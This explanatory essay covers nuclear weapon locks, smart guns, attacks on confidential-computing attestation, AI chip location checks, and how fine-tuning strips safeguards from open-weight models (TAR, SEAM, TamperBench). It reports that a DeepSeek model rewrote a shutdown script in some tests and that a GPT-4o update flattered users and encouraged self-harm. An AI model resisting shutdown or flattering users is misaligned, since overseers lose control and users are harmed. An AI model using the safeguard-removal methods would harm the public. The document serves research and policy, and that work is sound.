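1. Stop one deranged individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the locks then available would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully protect a seized weapon. He wrote that full protection would require engineers to develop a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

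### From three digits to twelve

The first locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half. The first electromechanical PALs also used four-digit codes, and Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, notes that they allowed unlimited attempts. If each guess took ten seconds, someone could try all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours. A rogue officer would probably not get that long alone with a weapon, but a thief might.

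Engineers then lengthened the codes to six digits and later to twelve, and limited the number of wrong guesses. If a lock allowed ten guesses (again an assumed figure), a thief guessing at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of opening it with a four-digit code, one in 100,000 with six digits and one in 100 billion with twelve.

Newer PALs also accept several codes. One message can unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the rest locked, and crews can practise with a training code that doesn't unlock anything.

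### Breaking the weapon on purpose

A longer code doesn't stop someone who bypasses the lock. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, gave up on building an indestructible lock and looked for a way to make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later types of PAL, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass leaves the weapon inoperable until the factory rebuilds it.

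Making a weapon unusable without its code is much easier than building a perfect safe. A safe has to keep its contents intact as well as out of reach, but a weapon's designers can let it be ruined. A nuclear weapon needs many parts to work together with very precise timing, so it is far easier to ruin than to set off. The protective layer only has to detect an attacker and disable the weapon before he can prevent it from doing so.

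A false alarm destroys something the owner needs, as it does with bank security modules that erase their keys. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, the armed forces expect a weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise, which insiders call the "always/never rule". A saboteur might even set off the protection to leave the country with fewer working weapons.

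The handbook describes one system that automatically damages critical parts when it senses an intruder, and another that lets a person disable the warhead by command. Some weapons lack one or both of these systems. Disabling a weapon prevents a nuclear explosion, but a thief would still have its plutonium, which is dangerous in other ways.

### What designers and officials claim

The boldest published claim comes from Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's 1987 book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*. They wrote that even an attacker with one of the later weapons, a set of its drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to detonate it without the code.

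That is almost a complete guarantee. It specifies the harm and assumes a very capable attacker with unlimited access to the weapon, but it doesn't specify how long the protection would last. It is also a report of what people believed, without published tests to support it.

Officials have usually promised less than a weapon that cannot be used without its code. In 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress that permissive action links (PALs) were there "to reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says they "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines its subject as "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

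These statements don't refute the 1987 claim. They cover every kind of lock in service, including old ones that were easier to defeat, and a department has good reason not to overpromise in a manual. But the 1996 wording came well after the best PALs had entered service, so it doesn't support the 1987 claim either.

Nobody outside the government can settle this question, because the designs are secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) collected what a computer-security researcher without a clearance could find about permissive action links (PALs). He reported that the newest type did not appear possible to bypass, but that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. Unlike attempts to break a good cipher, any attempts to defeat PALs have taken place in secret, so the public has to trust the organisations that built the locks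 to report honestly on them.

The Defense Department's published standards require that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. The department gives no such figure for theft or sabotage, and one would be hard to justify because a thief can deliberately create conditions that would arise only by chance in an accident.

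The 1987 claim is also nearly forty years old. Modernised weapons rely more on digital parts, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* warns that these could introduce new vulnerabilities. The department's new standards, *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), cover unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". The Department of Energy's order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) required protection against malicious components that could override a weapon's controls, and regular reassessment as threats changed. In August 2026 the department replaced that order with *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which has the same basic purpose.

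### Why a PAL has an easier job than a phone lock

A pay-TV card has to contain its key, because it must unscramble programmes in the customer's living room every evening. A nuclear weapon doesn't need its code until someone in authority decides to use it, so the code can stay elsewhere. From the published literature on related safety devices, Bellovin infers that the vital secret is not inside the lock, and that taking one apart would not teach an attacker how to arm the weapon. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, which suggests that American officials didn't think the lock depended on hiding its design. (The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".)

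An attacker also has no way to practise, because nobody can buy a nuclear weapon to experiment on the way people buy consoles and card terminals. A thief who triggered the protection in a stolen weapon would probably lose the only one he had.

The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) rightly describes PALs as "supplements to the administrative controls". The United States has only a few thousand warheads, so it can count and guard every one. No private owner can lawfully take one home and modify it. Anyone with access to a weapon must have a colleague present who understands the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised action. The government also screens these people's health, background and behaviour, and keeps checking them.

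If a thief steals a weapon, the government will send forces to recover it, so a lock that only delays the thief is still useful if it holds until they arrive. A burglary-resistant safe works the same way. But a PAL may have to hold for much longer than any safe, because guards know where a safe is, while a thief may hide a stolen weapon for months.

Even then, a PAL can't stop people who legitimately have the code. Elliott thinks it will probably always be possible for a small group of officers in the right positions to launch, disable or steal a weapon, and much harder for an outsider. The locked cockpit door on the Germanwings flight had the same limitation.

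### Locks that people didn't want

The armed forces resisted PALs at first. Officers resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust them, and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in war. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could put locked weapons closer to the front with less risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

Adoption of PALs was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were close to war, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region had no PAL. Finishing the installation took two more years. In 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, mechanical combination locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

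In the most famous story of a neglected lock, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the code for unlocking its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that when a congressional committee asked about this, the military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

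Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the eight code switches would "under normal conditions" be set to zeros. That might mean only that zero was the resting position, and the 1978 manual also gives a normal setting for the switches. But Blair reports that the earlier launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, and the crew turned another switch with the zeros still in place. The 1978 checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code.

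He also quotes an official history from 1977, which says the Air Force was removing the enabling code from the launch centres and would send it to crews only with an order to launch. The Air Force made the change so that one of the two crew members could sleep on duty.

Blair has the stronger argument. The official history confirms that until 1977 crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whether or not the zeros counted as a "code". Both crew members still had to turn keys, and Elliott describes a further check in which a second launch centre had to agree or the launch would be delayed for hours. But the coded lock added almost no protection, and a twelve-digit code would have been just as weak because the crews would have had that too.

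### Guns that recognise their owners

A handgun has few of a nuclear weapon's advantages, because its maker sells thousands of identical copies and anyone can buy one to study and take apart at home. Inventors have still tried for decades to build personalised or "smart" guns, which fire only for an authorised user. Some recognise a fingerprint or face, and others detect a radio device that the owner wears.

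The Armatix iP1, a German pistol, was designed to fire only when it was close to its owner's electronic watch. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed the magazine *Wired* that he could fire it without the watch, using about $15 of materials. He could also extend the watch's range, as car thieves do with wireless keys, and jam its signal so that the owner couldn't fire.

Owners worry at least as much about a gun that fails when they need it. In 2023 the American company Biofire showed Reuters a prototype with fingerprint and face recognition, and the gun twice failed to fire. The company's founder blamed pre-production parts, not the recognition system. Two failures in a prototype are weak evidence about the finished product, but the generals had feared that PALs would cause the same kind of failure.

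A lock that costs $15 to defeat may still be worth having. A small child who finds a gun in a drawer won't have the materials or knowledge to defeat the lock, and neither will someone who grabs the gun during a struggle. The lock offers much less protection against a thief who can take the gun home and look up a method.

Politics also held smart guns back. A 2002 New Jersey law would eventually have banned dealers in the state from selling most other handguns once a smart gun went on sale anywhere in the country. This gave gun-rights supporters a reason to keep the first one off the market, and in 2014 dealers in California and Maryland backed away from selling the Armatix after fierce protests. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the law with a milder one, which requires dealers to stock an approved model.

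### Pistols that convert too easily

Sometimes the owner is the one who wants to alter the gun. Small, illegal devices can turn some pistols into automatic weapons, which keep firing while the user holds the trigger. The federal firearms agency, ATF, counted 5,454 of these devices recovered by police between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

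American law already banned conversion devices, so California targeted the pistols. In October 2025 it passed a law that, starting on 1 July 2026, would stop dealers from selling pistols that people can readily convert with common household tools. The law applied mainly to Glocks and similar designs, and gun-rights groups quickly sued. Later that month, news emerged that Glock was discontinuing many of its models. It replaced them with a redesigned "V" series. The gun press widely saw the redesign as an attempt to keep existing conversion devices from fitting.

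A redesign of this kind may stop people who buy a ready-made device, but not for long if someone designs and sells a new one that fits. The redesign also doesn't affect the millions of older pistols that people already own, which will work for decades.

Glock could not simply copy the weapons laboratories and build a pistol that ruins itself when opened, because owners have to take their pistols apart to clean them.

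## Can a computer in someone else's hands prove what it is running?

The code for a nuclear weapon can be kept away from the weapon, but a hospital that rents a cloud company's computers to analyse patients' records has to put the records on those computers. Encryption protects the records in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt them to analyse them, and the cloud company's staff control the processor.

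Chip makers offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's is Confidential Computing. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to memory, using keys that the operator's software never receives. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

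### A signed report from the chip

Before the hospital sends any records, it needs to know that the protection is on. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement by a device about what software it is running, which the hospital can check from a distance. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD's version works:

1. Each processor contains a secret that no other processor has, and derives a private signing key from it.
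2. When the hospital's software starts, a small security processor inside the chip measures it. The measurement is a short number calculated from the software, and changing any part of the software changes the number.
3. The security processor puts the measurement into a report, along with the version of the chip's own internal software, and signs the report.
4. The hospital uses AMD's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine AMD chip, and compares the measurement with the one it expected. If both are right, it sends the key that decrypts its records.

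On a server that runs AI models, the graphics processor (GPU) does most of the calculation and signs its own report. The customer checks this report together with the main processor's, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

Even an honest report proves only which code the machine loaded, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology. It doesn't show that the code is correct, and neither does the signature on an aircraft's software.

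The scheme depends on the signing key staying secret. The hospital sees only some numbers and a signature, so it cannot tell whether the chip produced the signature or a thief with a copy of the key did. The thief can copy the expected measurement into a false report, sign it, and receive the hospital's records on an ordinary, unprotected computer.

### Three cheap attacks

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

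Physical attacks on secure enclaves exploit a shortcut in how the processor encrypts memory. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can have the processor write known values, record their encrypted forms on the wires to memory, and use those records to identify unknown values. Intel's early trusted execution environments (TEEs) prevented this by adding randomness, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), the same method would slow a server down badly, because a server may have to encrypt terabytes.

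Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* describes the two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to the newer DDR5 memory.

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Equipment cost | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX (DDR4) | About $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports |
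| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Under $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel, false reports on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5), Nvidia Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key, secret keys from AMD machines, false proof of Nvidia's protection |

Battering RAM could produce a false AMD report without stealing the signing key. The researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of an honest program, then put it back into memory while an altered program was starting. AMD's security processor accepted the recorded measurement as valid and signed a report that identified the altered program as the honest one.

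An earlier research team estimated that equipment for spying on memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and her colleagues spied on memory using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

Their equipment took the key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, but Goodin reports that the attack takes about three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase.

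Without breaking Nvidia's chip, Chuang and colleagues could present a report from a GPU in another computer and run their own work with no protection. This was possible because the chip's reports don't identify the machine using the GPU.

Every Intel processor has a different key, but a thief with one key can use it to pass off any number of unprotected machines as protected, because a customer who accepts a report from any genuine processor cannot tell that this key is stolen. Separate keys do limit the damage with payment cards, where a thief with one key can impersonate only one card.

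This was especially serious for Secret Network, a blockchain service that promised confidential transactions. Anyone could join by presenting a valid report, and all its machines shared a master key. The researchers extracted that key while working on a separate copy of the system. Extracting it would have exposed everyone's transactions.

### Whose job is it to guard the server?

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, for the same reason. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk. Intel also said that full protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own.

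This position is defensible. Large cloud companies guard their data centres closely, much as banks guard their security modules, and a TEE still protects a customer if a hacker remotely takes over the cloud company's software.

Critics complain that customers were promised more. Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and the AI company Anthropic writing that such an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". He counted more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. Schneier argues that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to withstand.

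The critics are right about the marketing. The makers did publish the exclusion, but many customers buy a TEE so that they don't have to trust the operator, who is the person best placed to open the server. The makers can honestly promise only that a TEE keeps secrets from the operator's software as long as nobody tampers with the hardware, and the customer can't check that condition. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that he had no way to verify whether a server was in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

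### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption doesn't show when the data was written. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. The new board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

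Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access, so the makers couldn't dismiss them as out of scope. One, called Fabricked, let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge the servers' reports, and it worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. *Mior* (2026) reached a similar result by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control.

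AMD has released updates for many such flaws, and each update raises the version number in the report so that customers can reject outdated machines. To prevent an outdated machine from reporting a newer version, AMD ties the signing key to the version number. The chip makes each key by repeatedly applying a one-way calculation to its root secret, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Someone with a newer key can therefore compute the older ones, but nobody can compute a newer key from an older one.

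Shen and Qin defeated this on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Using only software, they took over an old version of the security processor's program and extracted the root secret, from which they could calculate the key for every version. They got in through a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up program, which AMD can't rewrite.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is inadequate because customers can no longer recognise a machine with that flaw when the attacker can put any version in the forged report.

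A customer can also end up connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that an attacker could let the customer verify an uncompromised server and then divert the data to a compromised one. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

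### Trusting the building again

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a real fix requires new hardware, and proposes that the organisation running a server vouch for it alongside the chip maker. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors in places known to be secure, as some blockchain services have started to do. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends using a host that has no reason to cheat either side.

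These precautions are sensible, but they all require the customer to trust whoever runs the building, and the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. They also don't protect against a government, which Goodin notes might be able to use a valid legal order to make a cloud company attack its own machines.

### Where is the chip?

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers send them there through other countries. The agency enforcing these rules has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some members of Congress therefore want the chips to help verify their location.

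The most discussed design for checking a chip's location uses the delay in its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the server times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's holder can slow the reply down but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip in Beijing would need more than 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, so it couldn't pass as a chip in Malaysia. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

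Like attestation, the method fails if someone copies the key. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer on time for a chip in Beijing.

Separate keys help more here, however, because the exporter can keep a register of every chip and expect a report signed with each chip's own key. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys. Suppose each key costs $1,000 to extract and each smuggled chip brings in an extra $10,000 (both figures are invented). The smuggler would still make a large profit, but he would give up if each key cost $15,000. Nobody knows what extracting a key would really cost. TEE.fail's low cost doesn't settle the question, because the researchers borrowed Nvidia's reports and didn't extract a key from a GPU.

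### What is the chip doing?

Governments that signed a treaty limiting some kinds of AI development would need to check where the chips are and how people use them. Ordinary attestation could show that a chip had loaded a program they had approved, but developers may refuse to show their software to a rival government for approval.

*Attestable Audit* suggests a way around this. An auditing program inside a TEE examines the secret software and signs a certificate that the software has a certain property, without revealing the software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead uses measurements of the GPU's timing and memory.

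A certificate of this kind covers only the machines that somebody submits for checking. It also needs the neutral host that *Attestable Audit* recommends, and a country that keeps its AI chips in its own data centres is not a neutral host.

A stricter design would stop a chip from working without permission. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

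### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original Senate bill would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including tamper prevention and ways to verify what a chip is doing, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

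The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act 42–0 in late March 2026, NBC News reported. In July, unnamed sources expected the Senate to add the act to its annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report published by Senator Banks's office. The act was still under negotiation in mid-November and had not become law.

The committee's version is weaker than the original. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, including timing a chip's replies and periodic inspections. The act could therefore pass without putting any new check into a chip.

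If Foster is right, Nvidia has been clearer in private than in public about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the act and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

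His account is still plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. This shows that a chip can report its location when the customer is honest, but not that it can stop a dishonest customer from falsifying the report. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

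Trade associations also want proof that location checks work on a global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can produce such proof without deploying the checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. This objection is much stronger against licences than against timed replies, because an attacker who subverts a licensing system might be able to switch off thousands of chips at once, whereas one who subverts a location check learns or falsifies where chips are.

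### When the holder is a government

A government that wants to defeat the checks on its chips has nearly every advantage. It can study the chips in its own laboratories for as long as it likes and destroy as many as it needs to. It has no reason to fear the police, and it may value the chips far above their price. Protection that makes smuggling unprofitable could therefore stop a dealer in Malaysia but hardly slow this government down.

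If the tamper resistance fails, the party relying on it may also never find out, because a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. Failed inspections tend to be easier to notice, because the other side knows when a government turns inspectors away.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 and 500 are missing. If inspectors choose 60 from the register at random and ask to see them, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the holder has no time to bring the missing chips back. Rehman criticises the committee's bill for specifying "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

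Seals on the servers would help against interposers. An attacker who has extracted a key can remove the interposer, so an inspector who looks inside a month later may find nothing unusual. A broken seal would still show that someone had opened the case. A government laboratory might be able to copy the seal, but it would have to copy one for every server it opened, without knowing which ones the inspectors would examine closely.

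Location checks are useful even if a government could defeat them. A chip that stops responding may have broken down or lost its connection, or it may be on its way to another country, and inspectors can ask to see it. The check acts as tamper evidence, and a small inspection agency can use it to decide where to look first.

Against a state, revealing tampering is therefore more credible than preventing it, provided that someone discovers the tampering in time and acts on it. Inspectors who find 500 chips missing after six months can't undo what those chips have computed. The United States could refuse to sell that country more chips, which is a serious threat to a government that depends on them but a weak one to a government that can make its own.

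## Can an AI model be released so that its safeguards stay on?

Inspectors can count AI chips, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can duplicate. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds to what a user types. A developer sets them by training the model on enormous amounts of text, and can adjust them later with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning.

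Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the user decides whether these safeguards stay on.

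### A device sold to its attacker

Someone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards in private, much as a console owner can modify a console at home to play pirated games. The person with the model loses even less from a failed attempt than the console owner does, because he still has the original file.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can avoid the provider's filters by not running them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledges that the safeguards on its online service don't come with the weights, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). In November 2026 the safety group Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. The test concerned the model's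 own behaviour, not a user's misuse, but it suggests how much a model's good behaviour can depend on filters that the downloader doesn't have to install.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a user has to alter the model to remove them. Fine-tuning can do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), reports that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone can download one of these models instead of repeating the fine-tuning, which makes this a class break.

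According to the survey, even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose one person spends $50 removing a model's safeguards and 1,000 people use the result. The removal costs five cents per user. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise that to 50 cents.

The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image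 generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

The research group FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test* that a developer can't repair copies of a model that are already in use, so a method of getting past their safeguards keeps working indefinitely. The boot ROM flaw in the 2013 Xbox One is permanent for the same reason, but exploiting it requires modifying each console's circuit board.

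### Keeping the weights at home

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a customer's account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Users sometimes talk these models into giving harmful answers, but the developer can see when this happens, correct the model for everyone and cut off the person responsible.

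All of this depends on nobody stealing the weights. A thief who copies them can remove the safeguards, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. The keys in a bank's security module were similarly safe only while the bank controlled who could get near the machine. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would slow down, partly to strengthen the security of their weights.

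Some researchers have looked for an option between hosting a model and releasing it in full. A developer could release most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without those layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld portions of small models. Researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the size of the model or the share withheld.

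Another option is to encrypt the weights so that a computer can calculate with them without decrypting them. Existing tools can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. A developer could also lock a model to approved hardware, but that would rely on the chip reports that researchers have learned to forge.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

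If the weights are going to be public, the safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), published a method called TAR that does this by attacking the model during its training. It starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and repeats the following steps several hundred times:

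1. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it for 64 steps on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would regain less, while keeping its performance on ordinary subjects.

The training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × (danger remaining after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

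In the weapons-knowledge experiments, *a* was 4 and *b* was 1. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured danger. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding it for leaving the attacked copy as uncertain as possible.

They then attacked the finished models in 28 ways, mostly with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and sometimes 5,000. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing would score 25%.

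| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.3% | 67.3%, 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.6% | 68.2%, 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 68.2%, 55.8% |

Models with earlier defences scored 57% to 60% on biosecurity after the same attacks, so TAR's result was a large improvement. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10 to 12 percentage points. It also failed against two of the 28 attacks, which used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains relatively few parameters. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% against the ordinary one.

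Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that no attacker would spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost to remove its safeguards, because he could instead train a model without them. That is a reasonable limit, and it applies to every defence of this kind. In practice the limit is usually lower, because an attacker can switch to another open-weight model of similar ability if its safeguards are easier to remove.

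Later tests by other researchers have been less favourable to TAR. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. It multiplied a safety score by a general ability score, so a model had to keep both to score well. The TAR model came last, with a combined score of about 0.15, while a similar Llama model without a special defence got 0.32.

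The TAR model's safety score of 0.92 is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures only the share of dangerous questions the model got wrong. A model too damaged to answer any question would also score very high. The TAR model answered about 8% of the questions correctly, when guessing should have produced about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

### Making the model spoil itself

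The designers of nuclear weapon locks found it easier to make a weapon disable itself than to keep everyone out of it. Some AI researchers have tried the same approach with models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains how one such method, SEAM, works.

Training improves a model at a task by moving its weights in a particular direction. SEAM sets up the model so that the direction for harmful tasks is roughly opposite to the direction for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model to be better at causing harm should therefore make it worse at everything else, leaving it not much use.

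Kuo and colleagues found that safeguards of this sort generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, even when nobody had tampered with them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited because someone who spoils a downloaded model can start again from the original file, unlike a thief who ruins a single stolen warhead. He can try a hundred different settings overnight and keep whichever copy still works. A self-spoiling model therefore works only if it withstands every attempt he can make.

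### TamperBench

Until recently, each research team tested its own defence with its own choice of attacks, so nobody could compare the results. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent testers find that even the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues released *TamperBench*, a common set of tests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model with special defences. Seven kinds were malicious, and the other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material, which can weaken safeguards by accident. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering and kept the most harmful result, as a patient attacker would.

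The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger. When the researchers ignored it and looked only for harmful answers, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that has lost so much knowledge may also give bad advice about weapons.

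Even with this condition, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests on two larger models, one with 70 billion weights, gave similar or higher scores, so size offered no protection.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the best result among the five defended versions. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% for general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that difference came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences. One of these, a self-spoiling method, had an average score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of an undefended model's.

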